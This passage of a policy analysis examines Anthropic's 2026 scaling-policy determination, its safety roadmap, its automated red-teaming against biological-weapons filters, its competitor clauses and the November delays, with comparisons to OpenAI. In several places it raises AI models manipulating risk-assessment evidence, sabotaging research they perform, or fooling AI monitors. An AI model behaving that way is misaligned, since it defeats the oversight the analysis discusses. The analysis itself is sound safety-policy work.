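These statements are compatible because Anthropic was assessing one model in the system card and the pace of its research in the prospectus. Under its policy, a doubling of that pace counts if Anthropic either observes or expects it. Suppose that current models had raised the pace to 1.8 times what it would be without AI, and that Anthropic expected the next ones to raise it to 2.2 times. No current model would have met the threshold, but Anthropic could say that the company had, provided that the other conditions also held.

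This is a reasonable way to use an early warning. A benchmark trend becomes visible only after researchers have built the models that produce it, and those models may already be helping to build their successors. If Anthropic had waited to confirm the doubling from finished models, it would have had less time to prepare. The February report shows the danger of waiting, since Anthropic had almost no useful measure of pace even though the pace had probably already changed.

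### Checking a verdict that depends on a forecast

Outsiders can partly check a claim about past progress by testing the public models, calculating their own index and comparing trends. METR could check more because it had scores for internal models, and readers could at least see how its estimate changed under different assumptions. Outsiders have much less evidence for checking a forecast about unreleased models. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not describe them publicly because of the redactions.

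Zinner points out that Anthropic does not say in the prospectus which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Without these details, the forecast will be hard to judge even in hindsight. If progress had not doubled by summer 2027, Anthropic could say it had meant a later model. If it had predicted a pace of 2.2 times the baseline by June, others could compare that prediction with the results, though they might still disagree about the baseline. Anthropic could probably publish a number and a date without revealing the research methods it wants to keep from competitors.

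Anthropic's motives are hard to infer from the filing. A company has good reason to warn investors about a risk before they buy its shares, but faster research may also attract investors. The determination is at least more cautious than refusing to act until the evidence was complete. An insincere company would also have had an easier option, because the July wording lets a forecast count against crossing the threshold as well as for it. A developer could observe a doubling, predict that progress would soon level off, and conclude that it had not met the threshold. If it kept the forecast private, outsiders would have no more evidence to dispute that conclusion than they have to support Anthropic's.

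Anthropic said in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned to publish more soon about overall trends in acceleration. It said in the prospectus that further reports would follow. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report.

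## What changes when the automated-research threshold is met

Anthropic's determination of 10 November 2026 changed few of its obligations. Most of the company plan for automated research was already under way, and its deadlines are calendar dates that do not depend on the threshold. The industry-wide recommendation is far stricter, but Anthropic does not have to meet it. Crossing the threshold mainly means that outsiders must review heavily redacted risk reports, and that Anthropic may have to delay its models in certain cases, depending on its competitors. These duties are also uncertain, because they apply to a model and Anthropic based its determination on models it had not yet built.

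### The company plan beside the recommendation

Under its plan, Anthropic will complete "moonshot" research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will also reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. It will systematically assess its models' alignment. Its internal red-teaming will find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. Its risk reports will describe progress on all of this, and at least one disinterested outside expert will review them.

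The recommendation asks a developer to argue strongly for four results.

| What a developer should argue | Closest part of Anthropic's plan | What the plan leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Even state-backed users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through its products | Red-teaming that beats the bug bounties | A standard for how well the safeguards must hold |
| Nor will state-backed attackers who steal or modify its model weights, which probably means SL4 security | Moonshot security research | A commitment to reach SL4 |
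| Malicious insiders with the highest level of access will not be significantly helped to cause one | Eyes on everything | Limits on what the most powerful insiders can do |
| Its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves | Alignment assessments | A result that the assessments must reach |

The recommendation is that even well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. The red-teaming in the plan would find weaknesses, but Anthropic could find them all and still be unable to fix them. Similarly, Anthropic could complete its research projects on preventing theft and learn that SL4 was still years away.

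The recommendation on insiders explicitly includes the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. They can use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and some could modify a model to remove its safeguards. Anthropic thinks a developer will probably need an internal usage policy, and strong compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring to stop these people from getting around it. Comprehensive logs would provide much of the monitoring, but developers often find misuse in logs only after it has happened. The plan also does not specify who would act on an alert about the chief executive.

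Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence for the models themselves. By this stage AI might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the results, so a developer should consider carefully whether much of its key evidence is suspect. The plan includes adversarial tests of Anthropic's auditing methods, but it also relies on AI to search the logs for bad behaviour by AI. If the monitoring model had the same faults as the models it monitored, its failure to find bad behaviour would be weak evidence that there was none.

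### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic turns most of this plan into dated public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The RSP requires the company to maintain the Roadmap, report whether it met each goal, and set new ones. The goals are nonbinding and Anthropic can change them, but it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because the company cannot meet it. Anthropic hopes that public deadlines will make departments cooperate on safety work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

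In the RSP, Anthropic writes that it "will" complete the moonshot projects and achieve "eyes on everything", but in the Roadmap it expects to have accomplished only "most of" the goals by the time AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research. The company-plan column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and Williams and Freund interpret the commitment at this threshold as one to pursue the relevant Roadmap goals. On that reading, Anthropic would not breach its policy just because the threshold was met before it had achieved them.

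Anthropic had thought it plausible that AI would reach this threshold "as soon as early 2027", and it set several deadlines for 1 January 2027. The determination that the threshold had been met came seven weeks before those deadlines. At the last update before the determination, on 19 October 2026, the status of the goals was as follows.

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
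| Moonshot security research, first phase | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | Broadly achieved |
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Roadmap for policymakers | Not applicable after completion | Fulfilled in July by Anthropic's policy framework |
| Eyes on everything | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
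| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with new goals for data centres |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | None | Retired |

Anthropic had said it expected to finish all of these, except the company-wide security improvements, by the time the threshold was met. It had finished three of the six.

The moonshot research consisted of two projects. In the first, Anthropic built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and ran workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It did not focus on the physical security such a system would need. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. In the second project, it built a system that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights,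 which could expose someone who had secretly swapped or altered them. It also began cryptographically signing the internal traffic of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, which has already caught one rare, harmless fault. These results are useful but mostly prototypes, and a developer would need the finished defences to argue that it could withstand a leading state.

The alignment goal had a more mixed result. Anthropic kept its Constitution public and up to date, and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its recent system cards. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. As part of the same goal, it checked a representative sample of training data and rewards for conflicts with the Constitution. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing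 reviews had missed. Anthropic is now considering which alignment goals would be more effective. The RSP still includes systematic alignment assessments in the company plan, but the Roadmap currently has no dated goal to measure them against, at a time when the recommendation calls for much stronger evidence.

### How Anthropic beat its bug bounties

The red-teaming goal has the most concrete evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the original test, set in February, which required an internal method to be at least as good as all bug bounty participants combined at getting past the filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it could do this, because it was a research problem.

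Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with human submissions to the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison used the 8 bounty questions and 3 generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the participants had weeks or months.

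Comparing the system with the best submission for each combination is a fair way to measure the participants' collective ability, and the result is one-sided enough to be convincing. But the comparison did not cover chemical weapons, and the judgment that the system's findings were more substantial overall was Anthropic's own. Anthropic has promised a more detailed account.

The result is also more reassuring about Anthropic's testing than about its defences. If an automated system can find better attacks in two days than people found in months, a state could eventually build a similar system. Anthropic can use its findings to strengthen the classifiers before that happens, but the Roadmap goal did not require it to show that the stronger classifiers would withstand such attacks.

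### The consequences of "highly capable" status

Much of the RSP, including the duties on risk reports, ASL-3 protections and the Roadmap, applies whether or not Anthropic's models have crossed this threshold. METR had already reviewed parts of the February and August reports while Anthropic considered its models below the threshold.

The RSP classifies a model that crosses the threshold as "highly capable". If a risk report covers such a model and is "significantly redacted", Anthropic must obtain a full external review, in which at least one reviewer sees each section. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the LTBT can each make that judgement.

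The next report will probably qualify if Anthropic redacts it as heavily as it redacted METR's study of research acceleration. Few readers could assess a conclusion about the pace of research without the underlying evidence.

Highly capable status also activates two of the RSP's three clauses about competitors. These two can require Anthropic to delay development if it is clearly in the lead or if its rivals have strong safety measures. The third clause, about copying a competitor's better safeguards, applies at any capability level.

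Once Anthropic believes it has crossed the threshold, its next risk report has to address the gaps between its plan and the industry-wide recommendation, including SL4. This may be the most useful consequence, since Anthropic has so far been able to set these gaps aside by concluding that its models were below the threshold.

### A threshold met without a model

The RSP calls a model highly capable if Anthropic concludes "that it crosses the threshold". This makes sense for full substitution, because a particular model either can or cannot replace the company's researchers. It makes less sense for dramatic acceleration, which describes a pace of progress that several models may have contributed to.

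As Zinner notes, the determination rested on future models, and Anthropic did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Read literally, the determination means that Anthropic could have met the threshold for highly capable models before it had such a model.

The external review is the duty most at risk from this reading, because it is required only when a report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic's next report is due by 14 February 2027, six months after the last. If that report covered only models that Anthropic considered below the threshold, the company could argue that the review was optional.

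The competitor clauses are easier to apply to a forecast. The clause that applies when Anthropic is in the lead covers a model it has developed "or will imminently develop", so it could already apply if no competitor were close. The requirement to discuss the recommendation doesn't depend on a particular model, because Anthropic has to say whether "we've crossed" the threshold.

The literal reading would defeat much of the purpose of an early warning, since outside reviewers would be most useful before the most dangerous models exist. A better reading would treat the models driving the acceleration as highly capable, even if none would meet the threshold alone. The Responsible Scaling Officer has the authority to interpret the policy this way. The LTBT can also avoid the problem by requesting an external review, which it has been able to do since April regardless of the models' status.

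### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, twenty days after the determination, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. He explained that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause pushed back some launches and will last until the classifiers improve, but it does not affect models customers already use. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

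Anthropic separately delayed the next model's pretraining, the long initial stage of training. It moved the start by six weeks, from November to January, and will postpone it further if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Some news reports, including Johnson's, treated this delay and the pause in releases as one. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

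Anthropic is using the time partly to move staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after dozens had already moved. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company has also fixed over 18,000 internal security issues and set up highly restricted computing clusters. The clusters are more relevant to SL4 than the fixes, which are hard to assess without knowing how serious the issues were.

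Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He and Amodei could both be right, because a six-week delay may erase much of a company's lead while barely slowing its research. Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale research, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this will recover "some (but far from all) of the delay".

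Lifland expects more from another measure, a 14-day waiting period before Anthropic uses each new frontier-advancing model for research on improving later ones. He estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But his view that a waiting period would achieve more is plausible, because it applies to each new model and directly interrupts the process by which AI speeds up AI research.

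Neither the company plan nor the industry-wide recommendation for automated research sets a waiting period or any other limit on the pace of research, even though a company can cross the threshold because progress has become too fast. A developer could meet the recommendation in full, with excellent security and well-behaved models, and still improve its AI faster than governments could respond. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem. In October it wrote that "speed itself could become an important risk factor" and added a Roadmap goal to publish policy options by 15 January 2027 for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it had decided not to publish them.

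### Whether the policy required the delays

Based on what Anthropic has made public, the RSP did not require any of these delays. The company plan for automated research does not include a pause. The competitor clauses could require one, but the clause for a leading company requires clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, which seems inconsistent with the close race Amodei describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards the legislation he proposes.

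The release pause came closest to being required, because Anthropic has committed to keeping its weapons classifiers at least as robust as its first set. If they had fallen below that level, Anthropic would have had to strengthen them. But Amodei described a higher standard for more capable models. The RSP does not define that standard, so outsiders cannot use the policy to check whether Anthropic has met it when releases resume.

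In April, Anthropic added to the RSP that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the competitor clauses do not cover, and the November delays are good evidence that it meant this. The delays also complicate Anthropic's argument for version 3.0, that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the world less safe. Amodei hopes that competitors will follow Anthropic's example, whereas the earlier argument depended on them carrying on. A six-week delay is a fairly low-stakes way to test which is right, but it would not show whether a developer could sustain a pause long enough to reach SL4.

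Anthropic updated its RSP web page on 2 December, two days after the essay, but the page still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy. Anthropic had therefore not yet added the waiting period to the RSP or clarified whether a company can meet the threshold before any of its models counts as highly capable.

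## How competitors' conduct alters what a company commits to

Anthropic promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations, or something close to them, under certain market conditions, but not unilaterally. Appendix A of the RSP describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour changes what the company has to do. Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects to often have too little information to know whether they apply.

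### The three situations in Anthropic's policy

| Clause | Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | Its duty | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence that no competitor is close | Have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
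| Matching | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| Better mitigation | A competitor has a significantly better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that mitigation | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

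A highly capable model, here as elsewhere in the RSP, is one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

Under the lead clause, the size of the lead limits the length of the delay. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of its nearest competitor and counts anything over three months as a significant lead. If it stopped completely while the competitor carried on, it would have to wait about five months at most, and could then resume even without a strong argument for safety. It would have used most of its lead on safety, but would meet the recommendations only if the work could be done in that time. Karnofsky thought defences against state-backed attackers might take years, and Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay under this clause is unlikely to last long enough for a developer to reach SL4.

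The matching clause applies only if all the other companies at the frontier can prove that their models are safe. If Google and OpenAI could but one other company could not, Anthropic would have no duty to match any of them. When the clause does apply, Anthropic has to reach its competitors' level, not the recommended one. The two levels should be close, though, because the clause applies only if competitors can already make the kind of argument that Anthropic recommends.

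The clause on better mitigations is much easier to trigger, because it concerns a single competitor and applies at any level of capability. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If Anthropic had strong evidence that this monitoring worked significantly better than its own, and could run it at a similar cost, it would have to make a serious attempt to catch up. But the improvement has to reduce a risk Anthropic prioritises, and its table of those risks no longer includes cyberattacks. Williams and Freund welcomed the clause as support for a "race to the top" and encouraged other companies to copy it.

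### Two developers who cannot see inside each other

The clauses are easiest to test with only two companies. Suppose developer A has adopted Anthropic's clauses and concluded that its model is highly capable. Its only competitor is developer B. A can try B's public models and read its safety documents, but cannot see B's unreleased models or inspect its security.

| B's true position | What A can establish | Must A delay? |
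|---|---|---|
| Far behind | B is far behind | Yes, under the lead clause |
| Far behind | B might have a strong unreleased model | No |
| Close, with strong safeguards | B's safeguards are strong | Yes, under the matching clause, until A matches them |
| Close, with strong safeguards | B keeps the details secret | No |
| Close, with weak safeguards | Anything | No |

A might also learn that B has one better mitigation and have to try to match it, but this would not require A to delay.

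In two of these cases, A is free to continue only because it does not know enough about B. Under the lead and matching clauses, ignorance about a competitor can remove a duty but never add one, whereas the recommendations put the burden of proof on the developer. A also has little incentive to investigate B, because the only finding that could change A's obligations would be a reason to delay. Anthropic promises to use its best judgement when it is uncertain, and a conscientious company might act on a strong suspicion. However, "clear evidence" and "strong evidence" are demanding standards, so the company would have a good case, based on the wording, for continuing.

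If B has the same policy, the matching clause doesn't require either company to improve while both have weak safeguards, but it requires each to keep up with the other once both have strong safeguards and can prove it. The clause can therefore help preserve a high standard once everyone has reached it, but it does little to get them there. A could instead promise to reach SL4 by a certain date if B promised the same, which would commit both companies before either had built anything. The RSP contains no such offer.

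When Mowshowitz reviewed version 3.0, he considered the last row of the table, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards, the most likely case. He presumed that Anthropic would proceed as long as it felt its own safeguards were sufficiently better than the competitor's. Anthropic has since acted more cautiously than he presumed, most clearly when it paused new releases in November 2026, but it did so at its own discretion.

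Better evidence about competitors would make the clauses more useful. Amodei wants every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Trusted evaluators inside A and B might be able to confirm that B's safeguards were strong without revealing how those safeguards worked. A's situation would then move from the fourth row to the third, and A would have to match B.

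### Lowering a high standard or raising a low one

Earlier versions of the RSP also took competitors into account, but only as a reason to relax Anthropic's restrictions. Williams and Freund trace how these provisions changed. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help in the defence. The second version was much broader. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

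Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with more modest requirements and raises them if competitors are careful or far behind, whereas it previously started with demanding requirements and could lower them if competitors were careless.

With perfect information, the two approaches could lead to similar decisions. They differ most when a company is unsure about its competitors, which is most of the time. Under the second version of the RSP, developer A would have had to keep its strict requirements unless it could show that B was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The current version lets A continue with weaker requirements under the same uncertainty.

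OpenAI still starts from its own requirements and allows itself to lower them. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
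- assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin. But it was still linking to the April 2025 update as its framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time.

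OpenAI's clause has some advantages over Anthropic's. It depends on a competitor's release, which everyone can see, rather than on a forecast of what a competitor will soon develop. If OpenAI knows too little about a competitor, its own requirements stay the same. The clause also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements but doesn't oblige it to.

The weakness of OpenAI's clause is that the minimum standard depends on the least careful company. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a competitor releases a dangerous model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the competitor. Other developers with the same clause could do the same, so the whole industry except one company might fall from 8 to 3 while each company truthfully said it was safer than the worst. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would judge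 only the effect of its own adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this part of the framework soon after OpenAI published it.

Google DeepMind similarly says in its framework that the value of some mitigations depends on how widely developers adopt them. For security, if five companies have equally dangerous models and one guards its weights badly, a thief can steal its weights, and the other four companies' heavy spending on SL4 does little to protect the world. This is less true of measures against misaligned AI. A company that monitors its own models for sabotage protects against a danger it creates itself, so the monitoring is useful even if no other company does it. The collective action problem is therefore a better reason to make SL4 conditional on what competitors do than to make every recommendation conditional on it.

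### Marginal-risk arguments and the checks on them

A company can also cite its competitors to justify a particular decision without changing its policy. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

The argument that a model adds little risk when competitors sell similar ones can be correct for every company and still lead all of them to a bad result. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one of them to build a weapon. The chance of a catastrophe is 3% a year if any of the models is on the market and zero if none is. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another and the risk would stay at 3%. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, yet together the five are responsible for the whole 3%. A company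 can treat the other four models as unavoidable only if it cannot influence its competitors.

Anthropic has put some checks on its own use of these arguments. They apply if it determines that the absolute risk imposed across the industry by systems like its own is high, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The risk report must then cover four more subjects:

- how Anthropic's current and future models and mitigations compare with those of relevant competitors;
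- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation.

Advocacy is an unusual subject for a risk assessment, but it belongs in this one because a company that excuses its own risk by pointing to its competitors ought to be trying to change what those competitors are allowed to do. However, Anthropic has to report only the steps it took, so it could comply by reporting that it had done very little.

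The board and the LTBT must approve the risk report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision. The extra disclosures apply even if Anthropic relies only "partly" on marginal risk. The company could therefore publish a full comparison with its competitors, say that marginal risk played a partial but not major role, and go ahead without a vote. It is also unclear how the vote would work for a model released between reports. Mowshowitz liked this veto but wanted the board and the LTBT to approve any substantial increase in capability.

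Anthropic has to make the extra disclosures only if it finds that the risk across the industry is high. In February 2026 it rated all four of its threats as low or very low, assuming every developer behaved as it did, so it did not have to justify itself by marginal risk. If the company's assessments are too optimistic, the disclosure requirements never take effect.

### The argument for conditional commitments

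The main argument for these clauses is the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for version 3.0. OpenAI now makes a similar case. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company thinks a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and that it wants shared thresholds at which all developers would have to show their safeguards were adequate.

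Williams and Freund add an argument based on honesty. They describe three choices that Anthropic had if it could not build the required safeguards in time. The first was to pause and fall behind. The second was to keep the promise to pause but use the exception that applied when competitors were careless, which would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. The third, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly, explain why, and add other measures.

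Amodei also believes that a company at the frontier can change what its competitors do. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way to spread cheap improvements, like those covered by the clause on better mitigations. It seems less likely to persuade anyone to spend years on SL4, since a competitor could match a rival's reputation with something cheaper. Amodei accepts that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

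### The objection that everyone can wait for everyone else

A company that sees itself as more responsible than its competitors has a reason to stay ahead of them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a departing researcher had described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", in the belief that no competitor would act as responsibly. That belief would also make the matching clause's commitment to slow down harder to trigger. If Anthropic's leaders are convinced that no competitor takes safety as seriously as they do, they will probably not find strong evidence that all of them do.

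According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, this could get worse over time because loosened commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies more reason to loosen their commitments (*AI Safety Newsletter #69*). Williams and Freund similarly worried that version 3.0 might lead other companies to lower their own commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports or Roadmap. Eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic's, many of them modelled on it.

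Mowshowitz also raises a practical objection. A company that has to be able to stop will keep the staff, contracts and finances that make stopping possible. He fears that without a firm commitment, Anthropic will lose the physical ability to pause, or will not even consider it. This would also affect the lead and matching clauses, because both may call for a delay at fairly short notice. The delays of November 2026 are some evidence against the objection, but a six-week interruption is much easier to plan for than the year or more that strong security might need.

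In autumn 2026, OpenAI said it had paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt it competitively. This is some evidence that a careful developer would not be alone. When two leading companies are both holding back, the argument that a pause hands the lead to someone more careless is weaker. The matching clause did not necessarily apply, however, because a company that has paused is admitting that its safeguards need work, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about every other developer of highly capable models.

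### The dispute over the promise to pause

Critics of version 3.0 objected most to the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund published an early assessment on GovAI's website, which gave their own view and not the institute's. They first reacted rather negatively because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the details, partly because the old promise had always been conditional, and partly because no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

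They still thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else. For instance, it could have committed to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. These suggestions show that a company can make firm commitments short of an unlimited pause. A spending floor costs roughly the same whatever competitors do, so the collective action argument gives little reason to make it conditional.

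Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It has since done so. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company called in mid-2026 for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Amodei also proposed setting speed limits in law in his November essay. However, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

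The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. CAIS organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. They write that the company trades on its reputation for safety despite having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". CAIS specified in its announcement that the pledges were the unilateral commitments to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

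Anthropic announced the February revision on its website with a long explanation, and Mowshowitz notes that *TIME* reported it as the company dropping its flagship safety pledge, so it is unfair to say Anthropic made the change quietly. Williams and Freund make the fairer complaint that Anthropic had let people believe for years that the promise was more binding than it was.

The number and fame of the signatories are also weaker evidence about the pause commitment than they might seem. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who want faster development presumably signed for reasons other than wanting Anthropic to promise to stop. The signatories agree that Anthropic should not be trusted with so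 much power, but they could still have very different opinions about what it should commit to.

Anthropic had answered some of these charges in September, before the statement appeared, when a spokesperson told the departing researcher that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that the company cited the RSP as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That described the old policy better than the current one, which commits Anthropic to slowing down for safety mainly in the lead and matching situations.

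Amodei gave a fuller defence in October, in a reply to Calvin, who had listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Mowshowitz published the reply in full. Amodei argued that the change was necessary for flexibility and that Anthropic had made many sacrifices for safety over the past year, including its strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos. He also accepted that some of Calvin's other examples were mistakes.

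Flexibility is a good reason to stop listing exact controls for models that do not exist yet. It is a weaker reason to drop the promise itself, because Anthropic could have promised to keep risks acceptable without specifying how. Anthropic needs the argument about competitors to justify dropping the promise. Its voluntary sacrifices show that it will sometimes give up revenue or time without being forced to. But they are weak evidence of what it would do when it would rather not act, which is when a commitment matters most.

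Critics also question how much Anthropic will do alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the company's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research hopelessly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, the waits would add up to 84 days.

In the November essay, Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He still considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise does not depend on what competitors do. The RSP contains no equivalent promise, though Anthropic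 could have used it to specify what evidence would change its mind and who would decide.

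## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers make the link

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both treat automated AI research as a severe risk, but neither separates its own plans from its advice to the industry as clearly as Anthropic does. OpenAI's framework contains only commitments about its own models. Google DeepMind recommends security levels to every frontier developer, then uses the same levels, with some exceptions, to decide whether its own models are secure enough.

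OpenAI still seems to be using version 2 of its framework, from April 2025. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but its November system card uses the same risk categories and levels as version 2. The current version of Google DeepMind's framework is 3.1, published on 17 April 2026.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024.

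At the Critical level, a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators would show this. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

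The lagging indicator would give a very late warning, because after three months at five times the normal pace, a company would already have made 15 months of progress. OpenAI would therefore have to rely on the leading indicator, and it would need to agree internally on what makes a research agent superhuman.

OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, lists the requirements for each category. For biology and cybersecurity, a High rating requires security controls and, if the model is released, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity probably also requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls.

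This gap is surprising, because a model that does much of a company's research has more opportunity than most models to sabotage that research. OpenAI can add safeguards that the framework does not require, and it has done so.

At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. It had not specified those safeguards when it published version 2 of its framework, which requires it to "halt further development" until it has. As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. But OpenAI would write the missing standard itself, and its project would be halted until it did.

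The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

### A Critical rating in cybersecurity

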